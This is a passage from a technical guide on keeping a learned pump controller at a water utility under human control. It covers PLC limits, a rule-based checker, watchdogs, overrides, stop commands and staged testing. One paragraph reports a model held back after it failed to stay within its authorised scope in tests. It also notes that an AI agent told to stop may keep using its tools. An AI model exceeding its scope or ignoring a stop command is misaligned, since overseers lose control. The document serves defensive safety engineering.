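A shared electricity tariff can cause tanks to run low at the same time, even if the stations use different software and have separate water sources. In the earlier example with a $20 penalty, waiting for cheap electricity left the tank at 1.7 m. If five such stations pay the same prices, their tanks will hold a total of 4,200 m³ at 20:00, out of a capacity of 20,000 m³. Under the level rule, they would hold at least 10,000 m³.

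A regional power cut at 20:00 would empty all five tanks just before 22:00 at average demand. A utility with one portable generator could keep only one zone supplied. Even without a power cut, all five stations would start pumping at 20:00 and draw 1,000 L/s from the treatment works, while average demand is 600 L/s.

The Dutch trial confirmed that predictive control moves pumping to cheaper hours, but the conclusion that all five tanks would run low at the same time is inferred from the prices and tank sizes. A firm minimum of 3 m in every tank would extend the reserve to about 3 hours 28 minutes at average demand, but all five tanks could still reach that minimum together. The utility also needs to add up the water scheduled to be held across all the stations at each hour, and decide whether it would be enough if they all lost power at the same time.

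## Protective limits outside the learned controller

A minimum tank level protects customers only if something other than the learned controller enforces it. A utility cannot predict every command the controller might give, but it can limit how the pumps respond. Engineers add several layers of protection because each one misses some errors. Any layer that shares a part with the controller can also fail along with it.

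| Layer | What it stops | What it misses | What it must not share with the learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC limits on range and ramp rate | Speeds that lift no water, sudden stops, rapid restarts | Harmful sequences of permitted commands; power cuts | Code, network link, permission to change the limits |
| Rule-based checker | Commands that would soon drain or overfill the tank | Any hazard without a rule; plausible false readings | Code, demand forecast and, if possible, level sensor |
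| Watchdog | Crashed software, lost links, old data | Wrong commands that arrive on time | Computer, clock, power supply |
| Fallback control | Continued reliance on a failed controller | Pump failures; faults in its own sensor | Level sensor, computer, network link |
| Hard-wired protection | Overflow, low inlet pressure, overheated motors | An emptying tank; slow damage | Sensor, PLC, power supply, network |

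### Limits in the PLC

Every command passes through the PLC, so the simplest limits belong there. At the example station, the PLC could accept only "off" or a speed of 90–100%. It could also spread each change in flow over at least 60 seconds and allow each pump at most one start an hour. These limits suit the invented pumps and main, and a real station would need a surge study to set the minimum time for a flow change. The PLC has to store the limits itself so that they still apply when the network link fails.

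If the controller commands 80% speed, the PLC can ignore the command or raise it to 90%. Either way, the PLC should report to the controller what the pumps actually did. Otherwise, the controller will plan its next step as though its command had taken effect. Staff can also treat frequent interventions by the PLC as a sign that the controller's model no longer fits the station.

A series of permitted commands can still do harm. In the earlier example with expensive evening electricity, the controller drained the tank to 1.7 m by keeping both pumps off until 20:00. "Off" was a permitted command at 17:00 and at each of the next eleven decisions. A ramp limit also has no effect during a power cut, so the main needs its own surge protection.

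### The rule-based checker

A checker can use the tank level as well as the command. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that simple limits on the output can be so tight that the system imitates the limiter and the learned controller adds nothing. It also explains that fixed limits work poorly for slow systems, because the danger depends on a condition, such as the tank level, that a command does not change immediately.

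A better rule permits a command only if a simple backup could still keep the level safe afterwards. At the example station, the learned controller decides every 15 minutes. In the worst case for overflow, both pumps run and customers draw nothing:

level at next decision = level now + (0.2 m³/s × 900 s) / 500 m² = level now + 0.36 m

The checker should stop the pumps at about 7.6 m so that they have time to ramp down slowly before the water reaches the 8 m rim.

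To protect the 3 m reserve, the checker could start both pumps when the tank falls to 4.44 m, the level at which one more hour of peak demand would lower it to 3 m. On the expensive evening, the checker would overrule the controller at 18:05 and hold the tank at 4.4 m until 20:00. The utility would keep $34 of the $94 it would have saved by waiting. Starting the pumps at 3 m would keep $65 of those savings but leave no margin if a pump failed to start.

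This rule uses the highest expected demand, so a bad forecast cannot weaken it. It depends on pump capacity, so the checker would have to start the pumps earlier if peak demand exceeded that capacity. Ürkmez and colleagues saw a similar problem in their simulations of Randers, where the methods that failed had let both tank levels approach their limits at the same time. After that, no pumping schedule could satisfy both limits.

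Like the level rule, the checker is no help against a frozen level reading if it shares the controller's sensor.

### A test of a checker on the D-Town network

In *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, Islam, Yao and colleagues measured how much a checker improves a learned controller. They used D-Town, a standard simulated network with 400 junctions, 11 pumps and 7 tanks. The pumps form five groups, each either on or off, so the controller has 32 possible actions every hour. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined electricity cost with penalties for tank levels outside 20–80% of their range.

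The checker is a separate program that applies written rules in order of priority. If a tank is already outside its limits, the checker corrects the level. If the recent trend points to a violation, the checker acts early. Otherwise, it may adjust pumping to suit demand, and if no rule applies, it accepts the controller's action. The team simulated 168 hours with the controller alone and 168 with the checker added. The table shows the percentage of hours in which each tank stayed within its limits.

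| Tank | Reinforcement learning alone | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 97% |
| 3 | 64% | 94% |
| 4 | 61% | 62% |
| 5 | 80% | 92% |
| 6 | 98% | 83% |
| 7 | 69% | 81% |
| Overall | 76% | 85% |

Islam and colleagues left out Tank 2 because the controller's actions do not affect it. Across the other six tanks, violations fell from about 242 tank-hours to 153. The average distance outside the limits, counting hours without a violation as zero, fell by about a third.

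Normalised cost rose about 30%, from 0.168 to 0.218. The electricity bill may have changed by a different percentage, because the team used a nonlinear formula to normalise cost.

The most useful result for someone who has to approve a checker is that it can make a part of the network its rules don't cover perform worse than under the learned controller alone. One pump group affects both Tank 6 and Tank 7, but the rules used only the level in Tank 7. The checker improved performance at Tank 7 by 12 percentage points but reduced it at Tank 6 by 15.

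Before approving a checker, the utility should list everything each pump affects and confirm that a rule covers each item. For example, a checker that monitored only one tank could start the pumps while a neighbouring station was drawing from the same supply main, which could lower inlet pressure enough to shut down both stations. Extra rules may also conflict. If one pump group feeds a full tank and a nearly empty one, no command suits both, so someone has to decide in advance which tank takes priority.

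The study also covers only one simulated week, and it gave the checker and the controller the same perfect readings, so it doesn't show how they would handle faulty sensors. The checker adjusted pumping to demand as well as applying the safety rules, so the rules may not explain all of the change in compliance or cost. The statistical tests treat 1,008 hourly readings as independent, but a tank's level in one hour largely determines its level in the next, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty of the results.

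Even with the checker, tanks were outside their limits 15% of the time. Islam and colleagues attribute the poor result at Tank 4 to rapid level changes and delays. They call the results preliminary and plan to add rules for pressure, pump switching and water quality. A checker with this record could supplement hard-wired protection but not replace it.

### Watchdog and fallback

A watchdog is a timer that the learned controller must keep resetting. If the timer runs out, the PLC switches to the fallback control. The time allowed depends on the station. At night, with both pumps on, the water in the example tank rises 0.38 m in 20 minutes, which is harmless at a level of 6 m. In a direct-pumped zone with 50 seconds of stored water, the watchdog has to react within a few seconds.

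The heartbeat signal to the watchdog should come from the software that makes the decisions. If a helper program sends it, the signal can continue for hours after the decision software has stopped. One solution is a counter that increases only when the controller completes a new decision. The watchdog should also calculate the age of each sensor reading from the time of measurement, because a communications device can stamp an old reading with the current time and make it appear new.

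TR 5469 describes two kinds of backup: a simpler controller built without AI, or a safe action such as switching off the power. Switching off is unsafe when the tank is low, so the example station's level rule is a better fallback. The rule needs an extra instruction for the moment it takes over, because it leaves the pumps as they are when the water is between 4 m and 7 m. The learned controller may have left only one pump running, which the level rule never does by itself.

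The fallback also has to take over while it can still help. With one pump out of service, the other delivers 107 L/s against a peak demand of 200 L/s. If the level rule takes over at 3 m, customers have about four and a half hours of water, but at 1 m they have only an hour and a half.

Once the fallback is running, it should stay in control until a person restores the learned controller. Otherwise, an unreliable network link could switch the station back and forth between two controllers with different plans.

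### Protection that needs no software

The last layer is a set of switches that act on the pumps directly. At the example station, a float switch at 7.8 m could stop the pumps if the PLC failed to stop them at 7.6 m. At night, the water would take about 10 minutes to rise from 7.6 m to 7.8 m, and another 10 to reach the rim. Similar switches can respond to low inlet pressure or a hot motor.

A float switch that cuts power to the pumps at once would prevent an overflow but could break the water column in the main. The switch can instead signal the drives to slow the pumps, and a timer relay can cut the power if they are still running two minutes later. This delay would raise the tank level by less than 4 cm.

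Engineers usually wire a high-level float switch so that a broken cable stops the pumps. This protects against overflow, but if the cable breaks when the tank is low, the tank may run empty. A second float switch could start the standby pump when the tank is low, although it would not help with a power cut or a burst main. The utility therefore has to plan its protection against overflow and against an empty tank separately.

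### Calculating the effect of the layers

Process engineers estimate the combined effect of such layers with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They start with how often a dangerous error occurs and multiply by the probability that each layer fails to stop it:

overflows per year = dangerous errors per year × probability that the switch fails × probability that the operator fails

Suppose the learned controller at the example station makes one dangerous error every two years, the high-level switch fails 1 time in 100, and an operator who receives an alarm fails 1 time in 10. These rates are invented.

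| Arrangement | Overflows per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent switch and operator | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Independent switch, no operator | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 200 years |
| Switch uses the faulty sensor, independent operator | 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 20 years |
| Switch and operator's alarm both use the faulty sensor | 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 | 2 years |

The last two rows assume that the shared sensor causes every dangerous error, but the interval shortens greatly even if it causes only some of them. If one error in ten comes from a fault that also disables the switch, the interval with an operator falls from 2,000 years to about 183. The multiplication is valid only if each layer is no more likely to fail when the controller or another layer has already failed.

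These intervals are also per station, so a utility with 100 such stations, each with an independent switch and operator, should expect an overflow at one of them about every 20 years.

### Which credits engineers accept

The invented figures are close to common practice, except that the controller's error rate is higher. In *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, Beedle (2020), a safety consultant, works through an example in which liquid overfills a vessel. He assumes 0.1 dangerous failures a year for an ordinary control loop, a 0.1 chance that an operator fails to respond to an alarm, and a 0.01 chance that a relief valve fails. When the level control loop itself causes the overfilling, he does not count the alarm on that loop as protection.

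Beedle thinks the figure for control loops is often pessimistic. At that rate, a site with 200 loops would have a dangerous failure every few weeks, and he doubts this matches experience. Staff also catch many gradual faults in time. But this experience comes from conventional loops, so a utility has little basis for assuming that a learned controller would fail at the same rate.

The switch's chance of failing when needed stays near 1 in 100 only if staff test it regularly. If it develops dangerous hidden faults at an assumed rate of 0.02 a year and staff test it annually, it will be out of action about 1% of the time. If they test it only every ten years, it will be out of action about 10% of the time, and the average interval between overflows will drop from 2,000 years to 200.

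The operator's 1 in 10 failure probability also depends on the alarm equipment. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that ordinary alarm hardware contributes a failure probability of 0.045. To keep the total at 0.1, the operator could fail only about 1 time in 17. Better hardware contributes 0.024, so the total would stay above 0.01 even if the operator never failed.

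Teaching material from Purdue University allows credit for the operator only once, and only if the alarm sounds at a continuously staffed place. Under that rule, an on-call worker asleep at home would not count, so an unsupervised station would have the 200-year interval.

Engineers cannot claim full risk-reduction credit for each of several software layers. According to the consultancy Kenexis, IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants, limits an ordinary control system to a risk reduction factor of 10 and allows no more than two items in the same scenario to rely on it. Engineers usually count the failed control loop as one of the two. They can therefore credit the PLC limits, the checker and the watchdog with a combined factor of 10 at most, and they can claim no credit for them if they run on the computer that failed. Kenexis also warns that a standby copy of the control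 system does not count as an independent layer.

Engineers disagree about how much separation is enough. Beedle suggests that two loops in one control system may be reasonably independent if they use separate input and output cards. In his example, accepting this argument lowers the required safety integrity level (SIL) of a vessel's emergency trip from 2 to 1. A SIL 1 function fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, and a SIL 2 function fails on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

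The calculation also assumes that the switch rarely has to act. If a learned controller filled the tank so high that the switch stopped the pumps every week, the tank would overflow within a week of the switch failing. Overflows would then happen about as often as switch failures, or once in 50 years at the assumed fault rate. Operators could detect this pattern long before an overflow by logging how often each protective device acts.

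### Machine learning in a safety function

Functional-safety standards set requirements for equipment meant to prevent harm. IEC 61508 is the general standard and applies to product development, while IEC 61511 applies to process plants, according to a presentation from the Norwegian university NTNU (2024). A safety function has a sensor, a device that makes the decision and a device that carries it out. At the example station, these could be the float switch, a relay and the contactor that cuts power to the pumps.

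*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that the software part of the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. TR 5469 lists this entry as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it covers only AI that corrects faults, and notes that it is under review. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German commission on safety standards, found no usable guidance on AI in IEC 61508.

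TR 5469 was an attempt to fill that gap. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. It classifies AI by its relation to the safety function. The table shows this classification with examples for a pump station.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Pump-station example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A neural network decides when to cut power to the pumps |
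| A2 | Works within the safety system but makes no decisions for it | Software looks for faults in the float switch |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A language model drafts the shutdown logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the float switch has to act |
| D | Is outside and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour | Software on a separate network predicts energy bills |

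The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards fully cover Class I and partly cover Class II, which needs additional methods. According to the report, no known methods reduce the risk enough for Class III at levels A to C, and deep-learning models will probably fall into Class II or III.

A learned pump controller is therefore not exempt just because a separate switch provides the final protection. At level C, the report also expects training to finish before operation begins. Only level D allows a system to keep learning while it runs. The PLC limits and the checker can help a utility argue for level D, but the utility would have to demonstrate that they keep the controller from affecting the switch.

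For systems with a learned component, TR 5469 favours a sound overall design over improvements to the AI alone. Its options include a simple backup, a supervisor with fixed limits, and several AI models that vote on each action. Voting would add little protection at a pump station if all the models had trained on the same simulator with hourly time steps, because their training would have included no surges. TR 5469 recommends varying the development teams, training data and hardware to reduce such shared errors.

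*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, also says that developers need other arguments to show that AI is safe, because they build it by methods very different from those in conventional safety standards. The IET cautions that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is in development. Part 1 will include requirements, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance covering conventional safety functions around a system with AI, which is the arrangement recommended here. Part 3 will contain examples, and comments on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* from ISS, the Serbian standards body.

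IEC 61508 is close to a new edition. National committees voted on a draft of the software part between February and May 2025 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025). The part on system requirements reached the final-draft stage in May 2026, according to *IEC 61508-2 ED3* from DPS, Albania's standards body. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). For process plants, the set of standards IEC sells (2026) still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 61511's main part, with a 2017 amendment.

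A utility should look closely at any claim that a learned controller is certified for functional safety. TR 5469 points out that ordinary software libraries beneath a neural network can meet existing standards even when the trained model does not. A certificate may therefore cover the PLC or the software that runs the model, but not the model's decisions.

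## Designing an operator override that works

Interlocks and checkers protect against hazards that someone anticipated. For other hazards, the station needs an operator who can take control of the pumps from the learned controller. This override is a sequence of steps, although designers often think of it as a button. The operator has to notice a problem, find its likely cause and choose a response before pressing the button, and then run the pumps without creating a second fault. The override works only if the operator can do all of this before the tank empties or overflows.

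### The steps of an override

If the learned controller at the example station leaves both pumps off when they should be running, a control-room operator can restart them through SCADA. If nobody is in the control room, an on-call worker has to drive to the station. The times in the table are invented.

| Step | Choices | Control-room operator | On-call worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Watch the screen or wait for an alarm | 10 min | 25 min, including 15 to reach the worker |
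| Diagnose | Use remote readings or inspect the site | 5 min | 55 min, including 45 of travel |
| Decide | Correct a setting, switch to the fallback control or run the pumps by hand | 2 min | 5 min |
| Gain control | Use the remote stop or the switch at the pump | 1 min | 5 min |
| Act safely | Start one pump or both, and choose how fast | 2 min | 10 min |
| Total | | 20 min | 100 min |
| Hand back | Return control at once or after a trial in advisory mode | No deadline | No deadline |

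The right decision depends on the diagnosis. If only the controller is at fault, the level rule can take over and the operator can attend to other stations. If the level sensor is at fault, the level rule will fail too, so someone has to run the pumps by hand and keep watching. An operator who starts both pumps by hand at night and then forgets them will overflow the tank.

### How much time the tank provides

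After pumping stops, the time available is the volume of water in the tank divided by demand:

half-full tank at average demand: 2,000 m³ ÷ 0.12 m³/s = 4.6 hours

20% full tank at peak demand: 800 m³ ÷ 0.2 m³/s = 1.1 hours

In the first case, the on-call worker has almost three hours to spare. In the second, the tank runs dry 33 minutes before the worker can restart the pumps, although a control-room operator would still have time. A late restart also leaves no margin for another fault, because both pumps together only match peak demand. The tank stops draining but does not refill until the peak ends.

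An optimiser that runs the tank low to save money leaves the operator less time to respond. In the earlier invented example of an evening with expensive electricity, waiting for the cheaper price saved $94 but left 1.7 m of water in the tank at 20:00 instead of 6 m. At average demand, that cut the operator's response time from 6.9 hours to 1.9. The controller's reward did not include response time, so the utility has to protect it with a minimum tank level.

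### Setting the minimum tank level

The minimum level has to cover the water that customers use while staff restore pumping, plus a reserve:

minimum level = reserve + (demand × time to restore pumping) ÷ tank area

The table assumes that the pumps fail at the start of the evening peak and that the utility keeps 1 m for firefighting and for water it cannot draw from the bottom of the tank. The reserve and restoration times are invented.

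| How staff restore pumping | Time | Water used | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart through SCADA | 20 min | 240 m³ | 1.5 m |
| Visit the site and restart by hand | 100 min | 1,200 m³ | 3.4 m |
| Visit the site, then bring and connect a generator | 250 min | 2,664 m³ | 6.3 m |

If the checker waits until the level falls to 3 m to start the pumps and they fail to start, the worker restores pumping before the tank empties but 17 minutes after customers have begun to use the reserve. Raising the start level to 3.4 m gives the worker enough time to restore pumping before customers need the reserve, and reduces savings by about $9 on the expensive evening. The more cautious start level of 4.44 m in the previous section leaves 43 minutes to spare.

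Neither minimum level stores enough water to last until the generator is running. A minimum of 6.3 m would, but it would leave the optimiser little more than a metre of tank depth and give up most of the savings. A permanent generator might cost less over its lifetime than those lost savings, and it would also shorten the outage. State rules may require more storage than the amount calculated here.

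The formula should use the highest demand that could occur before the failure is repaired. At 04:00, customers draw only 40 L/s, but a repair that lasts until 08:00 runs into the morning peak.

The minimum tank level depends as much on travel time as on the tank. During peak demand, every extra 10 minutes of travel requires another 0.24 m of water. If one worker covers two stations that fail together, and the second is 45 minutes' drive from the first, pumping at the second resumes after 175 minutes, so its tank would need a minimum of 5.2 m. A utility that changes its standby roster should therefore recalculate its minimum levels.

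### Zones without a tank

In the tankless version of the example station, the stored water lasts 50 seconds at peak demand and about four minutes at night, so automatic protection has to act before the operator does. The PLC could detect low pressure within 5 seconds and bring the standby pump up to speed in another 20, by which time customers would have used half the stored water at peak demand. The operator then finds the cause and chooses how the station should run until someone repairs the fault.

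That choice should include a mode that controls pressure automatically. At its booster stations, the Australian utility Urban Utilities can select pressure targets that follow a timetable or the measured flow, a preset pressure for firefighting, or a manual mode that holds the pumps at a fixed percentage of output. Two further modes give control to staff on site. A fixed output works poorly overnight in a direct-pumped zone. If the example pumps ran at constant full speed, their outlet head would rise from 60 m at peak demand to about 74 m at night.

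### Alarms that come early enough

The usual pump alarm, "fail to start", misses the fault in the table of steps. It compares the command with the pump's actual state, so it stays silent if the learned controller never tells the pump to start. An alarm on the tank level will sound eventually, but its threshold has to allow for travel. The on-call worker needs 90 minutes after the alarm sounds, so at peak demand the threshold has to be at least 3.2 m to protect the 1 m reserve. A better alarm calculates how long the water will last and sounds when that time approaches the time staff need.

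ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, is the main reference for alarm management in the process industries. The City of Tulsa's *SCADA System Improvements Alarm Standards* (2022) applies it to a water utility. Tulsa ranks each alarm by the severity of the consequences and the time available to respond, and aims for fewer than 1% of alarms to be critical, about 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. When no operators are in the control room, its software calls staff only for critical alarms.

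This ranking could fail at an unattended station. Tulsa counts a boil-water order as a severe consequence, but its matrix makes a severe alarm critical only if staff must respond within 15 minutes. An emptying tank with 4.6 hours of water left would be ranked "high" rather than "critical", and the software would not wake anyone. The people who set the alarms may overrule the matrix, and should at a station like this one. They could instead rank alarms by how much time would be left after staff are called out, travel to the station and do the work.

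Too many alarms can also hide the one that matters. *Introduction to ISA18.2 Alarm Management Training* (Nasby, 2013) gives the standard's recommended maximum as one alarm per operator every 10 minutes. The automation company Emerson publishes a looser target of one or two, and calls for action above three. If one person covers forty stations overnight, even a limit of two alarms every 10 minutes allows each station only about seven a day.

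Tulsa defines an alarm flood as starting when 10 or more alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ending when the rate drops below 5. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can keep up with 10 alarms in 10 minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple. If a regional power cut causes five stations to each report a power failure, two stopped pumps, low pressure and a lost link, the operator receives 25 alarms almost at once. A single message for each zone, with the hours of water left, would show which station needs help first.

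### What the operator needs to see

The display should put raw readings beside the values the learned controller is using. Suppose the level reading freezes at 5 m while both pumps fill the tank at night, and nobody answers the alarm for two hours. The controller's page shows 5 m and a plan to keep pumping, which would be sensible at that level. But the level calculated from the flow meters is 7.3 m, and the tank will overflow in 36 minutes. An operator who sees both figures, and the time since the sensor reading last changed, has most of the information needed to diagnose the fault.

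Pump status needs the same treatment, because a command to run is weak evidence that water is moving. Seattle Public Utilities' *Chapter 10 I&C (SCADA)* (2021) takes the running signal from a contact in each motor starter and also calls for measurements of flow, pressure and power. If the starter shows that a pump is running but the flow is zero, the operator can suspect that a valve is closed or that the pump is turning too slowly to lift the water.

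The screen should also show what the controller plans to do over the next few hours. Otherwise, the operator can't tell whether the controller is waiting for cheap electricity or has failed to start a pump. Newton, in *Building The Augmented Operator*, wants managers to train operators to question model outputs, which is difficult if operators can see only the outputs.

### Switches and priority

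On a hand-off-auto switch, the Hand position runs the pump regardless of automatic commands. Seattle's drinking-water pumps have a similar switch marked Local, Off and Remote, and the PLC may start a pump only when the switch is in Remote. A person at the pump can therefore keep the control room and any software from starting it by turning the switch to Local or Off.

Local priority protects someone working beside the machine. Peel Region's *Sewage Pumping Station Type III P&ID* (2024), a Canadian standard drawing, treats a valve as remotely controlled only if the switches on the local control station and on the valve's own actuator are both set to Remote. But a worker who leaves the site with a switch still in Local has disabled remote control. The control room needs to see the position of every switch, and the crew should confirm those positions before leaving. Richmond's second flood resulted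 from a manual switch-off that nobody reported.

A workable order of priority at the example station would be hard-wired protection first, then the local switch, the control room, the fallback control and finally the learned controller. The utility should also give the control room two separate commands, one to stop the learned controller and leave the pumps under the level rule, and another to stop the pumps. An operator who has only a single stop button may shut off the water supply when the only problem is the software.

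A hand mode that bypasses the PLC also bypasses the minimum speed and slow ramp in the PLC's logic, so the drives should store those limits too. Motor protection should keep working in every mode. In a standard wiring design for its sewage pumps, Peel Region (2024) requires motor protection and leak detection to work without a PLC.

Some restrictions, such as the earlier limit of one start per pump per hour, should apply to the learned controller but not to a person. If a pump starts at 17:55 and trips at 18:00, that limit would keep the operator from restarting it until 18:55. In manual mode, readings from the motor's temperature sensors can determine whether another start is safe, or the operator can use the standby pump.

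### Taking over without a jolt

Switching control can cause a fault even when both controllers work correctly. Suppose the learned controller is running the pumps at 95% speed and delivering 154 L/s, while the manual speed setting is still at 80% from a drill last month. If the operator switches to manual, the pumps slow down too much to lift any water to the tank, but the running lights stay on.

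The manual setting should follow the pump's actual speed while the software is in control, so that the speed stays the same after the switch to manual until the operator enters a new value. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. Turning a three-position switch from Auto to Hand may still stop the pump, because Off is usually in the middle. Staff can switch the pumps one at a time to avoid stopping both at once, or a short delay in the circuit can keep a pump running while its switch passes through Off.

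What counts as a safe first action depends on the state of the station.

| Condition when the operator takes over | First action |
|---|---|
| Tank nearly full | Stop the pumps slowly |
| Tank low, source and main sound | Start one pump, then the other |
| Tank low, main broken | Isolate the break before pumping more water |
| Inlet pressure too low | Run one pump or none, and find out who else is drawing water |
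| Direct-pumped zone | Keep pumping under automatic pressure control |

Before restarting the pumps, the operator should read the pressure in the main beyond the check valves. At the example station, it should be about 57 m with the pumps off and the pipe full. A much lower reading means that water has left the main, for instance through a break, and air may have entered.

If the pressure is normal, the operator can start one pump, wait a few minutes for the flow to settle and start the second. If a drive raises the flow evenly to 107 L/s over 60 seconds, the pressure should rise by about 4 m, according to the surge formula. Without a drive, the rise could reach about 18 m, because the pumps produce at most 75 m. The ordinary stop button should slow the pumps gradually to avoid the much larger surge from an abrupt stop. A separate emergency stop can cut the power at once when a person is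 in danger.

### Commands that outlast the stop

A PLC may still carry out commands it received before the operator stopped the learned controller. Suppose the controller has sent the PLC two timed commands, to stop both pumps at 17:00 and restart them at 20:00. At 16:45, the operator hears of a large fire, stops the controller and leaves the pumps running to keep the tank full. At 17:00, the PLC stops both pumps anyway. The screen correctly shows that the controller has stopped, but the water level in the tank is falling by 1.44 m an hour, not counting any water the fire crews draw.

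Gleb Tsipursky argues in *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (Water Online, November 2026) that a stop command must also apply to tasks already waiting to run. These can include timed commands in the PLC, messages waiting for a broken link to recover, and schedules in SCADA. The PLC can reject them all if each command carries a number identifying the control period in which it was issued. An override would change the number, making every older command invalid. Commands should also expire. The example controller decides every 15 minutes, so a command more than 20 minutes old is no longer useful.

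If the PLC retains a start command while the Local/Remote switch is in Local, the pump may start as soon as someone turns the switch back to Remote. The PLC should require a new start command instead.

Cancelling the controller's commands does not undo some of their effects, so these need checking. For example, if the controller has lowered the level at which the pumps start from 4 m to 2 m, the fallback control will start them too late. The fallback therefore needs its own copy of the settings, protected from changes by the controller. A valve that is halfway through a slow closure should usually finish closing or reopen, because cancelling the movement would leave it partly closed.

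Tasks may also be pending outside the control system. Water Online (2026) describes a leak-finding agent that can check which crews are free, draft a work order and ask a manager to approve it. If similar software has scheduled maintenance on the standby pump for the next morning, whoever takes over the station needs to know.

### A stop that does not depend on the software

The stop has to work at a layer below the learned controller, because a crashed or compromised program may never act on a message telling it to halt. At the example station, the PLC could disconnect the controller's commands and select the level rule, using logic that the controller has no permission to change.

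Guidance on AI agents, which can use other software to carry out tasks, supports this approach. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cut an agent's network access and its link to the computers running the model, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI held back that model in September 2026 after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. A utility should therefore not count on such a model to obey a stop command.

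The PLC can fail too. From 27 July 2026, attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of internet-connected PLCs at US water systems, and some operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure. The FBI found that the impact depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, according to the alert quoted in PJ Media's *The FBI’s Water Warning Raises a Hard Question for Every Mayor* (2026). A remote stop that passes through the PLC would not work in such an attack, so the station also needs a switch that acts directly on the motor's control circuit.

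A physical switch may still depend on software. *Local Control Stations and Miscellaneous Electrical Devices*, a specification from Anchorage's water utility (AWWU), includes a guarded red stop button and a hand-off-remote selector that connect through DeviceNet, an industrial data network. Anyone approving an installation with such switches should ask whether they still work when the network fails.

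### Drills and standby rosters

A drill should replace the invented times in the table of steps with measured ones. If travel takes 70 minutes instead of 45, the minimum level for a site visit rises from 3.4 m to 4.0 m. On-call workers should carry out the drill at night, without the vendor's help, while the tank holds enough water to allow for a mistake. Operators who seldom take over may lose the skill, so each of them should take a turn at the drill.

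The drill also has to test whether the override stops pending commands. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes such a test for broadband networks. Staff give the software several harmless tasks, withdraw its permission halfway through, and check independently that queued changes and tasks passed to other programs have stopped. A green light on the dashboard is not enough evidence. At the example station, staff could isolate the standby pump, queue a start command for it, trigger the override, and watch whether the starter moves at the scheduled time.

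Homeland Security News Wire also recommends testing agents while they work together. A utility with ten learned controllers should test whether one operator can stop all ten and how long that takes.

Other drills can remove something staff normally rely on, such as the SCADA link or the level sensor. Where practical, Tulsa requires operators to practise unfamiliar alarm responses before the alarm system enters service. It also tests alarms by bringing the measured value to the alarm point, because changing the alarm setting instead would not prove that the sensor can detect the problem.

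The roster should name a second person to call if the first does not answer within a few minutes. It also has to include people with the skills the equipment requires, such as an electrician if the backup generators need one, as Richmond's did.

### Signs that the override exists only on paper

A utility can start by reviewing its log of past overrides. If the log is empty after a year, the controller may have worked well, or nobody may have been watching. To help tell which, the utility can compare it with the log of checker interventions. If the checker intervened forty times and no operator ever asked why, nobody was supervising the controller.

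Another sign that an override may not work is an on-screen stop button that runs on the same computer as the learned controller. So is a Hand position that nobody has used since the station opened, or a procedure that tells the worker to call the vendor before touching the pumps. If the software takes control back after a fixed time, an operator busy with a burst main may lose control of the pumps without noticing.

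Management can also weaken an override. Operators may hesitate to use it if they need a supervisor's permission at 03:00 or have to explain every lost dollar of energy savings. The utility can test for this by asking the newest person on the night roster, without warning, to take over the station and timing how long they take.

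## Testing the station before it runs without supervision

The learned controller and the protection around it need their own tests, in addition to the takeover drill that tests the staff. CISA and its partners advise owners to test the AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that include control hardware, before moving it into production.

### The order of the tests

The table gives a test sequence for the example station, with invented thresholds. A dangerous event here means a command from the learned controller that would have emptied or overfilled the tank, or damaged the main, if nothing else had stopped it. The utility should write down its own thresholds before the first test, when nobody has a reason to relax them.

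| Stage | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|
| Offline simulation | The simulator reproduces a recorded month of tank levels to within 0.3 m | The level stays between 3 m and 7.6 m for 1,000 simulated days |
| Surge modelling | Engineers have confirmed the pipe profile, pump curves and valve timings | The harshest permitted start and stop keep the whole main within its pressure limits |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | The PLC holds the final limits and fallback control | The station passes every fault test listed below |
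| Shadow operation | The controller receives live data but cannot send commands | For four weeks, level forecasts an hour ahead are within 0.2 m, and engineers can explain every proposal the checker would reject |
| Advisory use | Operators can read the controller's plan | For four weeks, operators follow most proposals and record a reason for each refusal |
| Supervised control, 10:00–16:00 | Staff have passed the override drill | 30 days pass without a dangerous event, counting the hours after each handover |
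| Supervised control, day and night | The utility has set its conditions for withdrawal | Six months pass without a dangerous event, including the season of highest demand |

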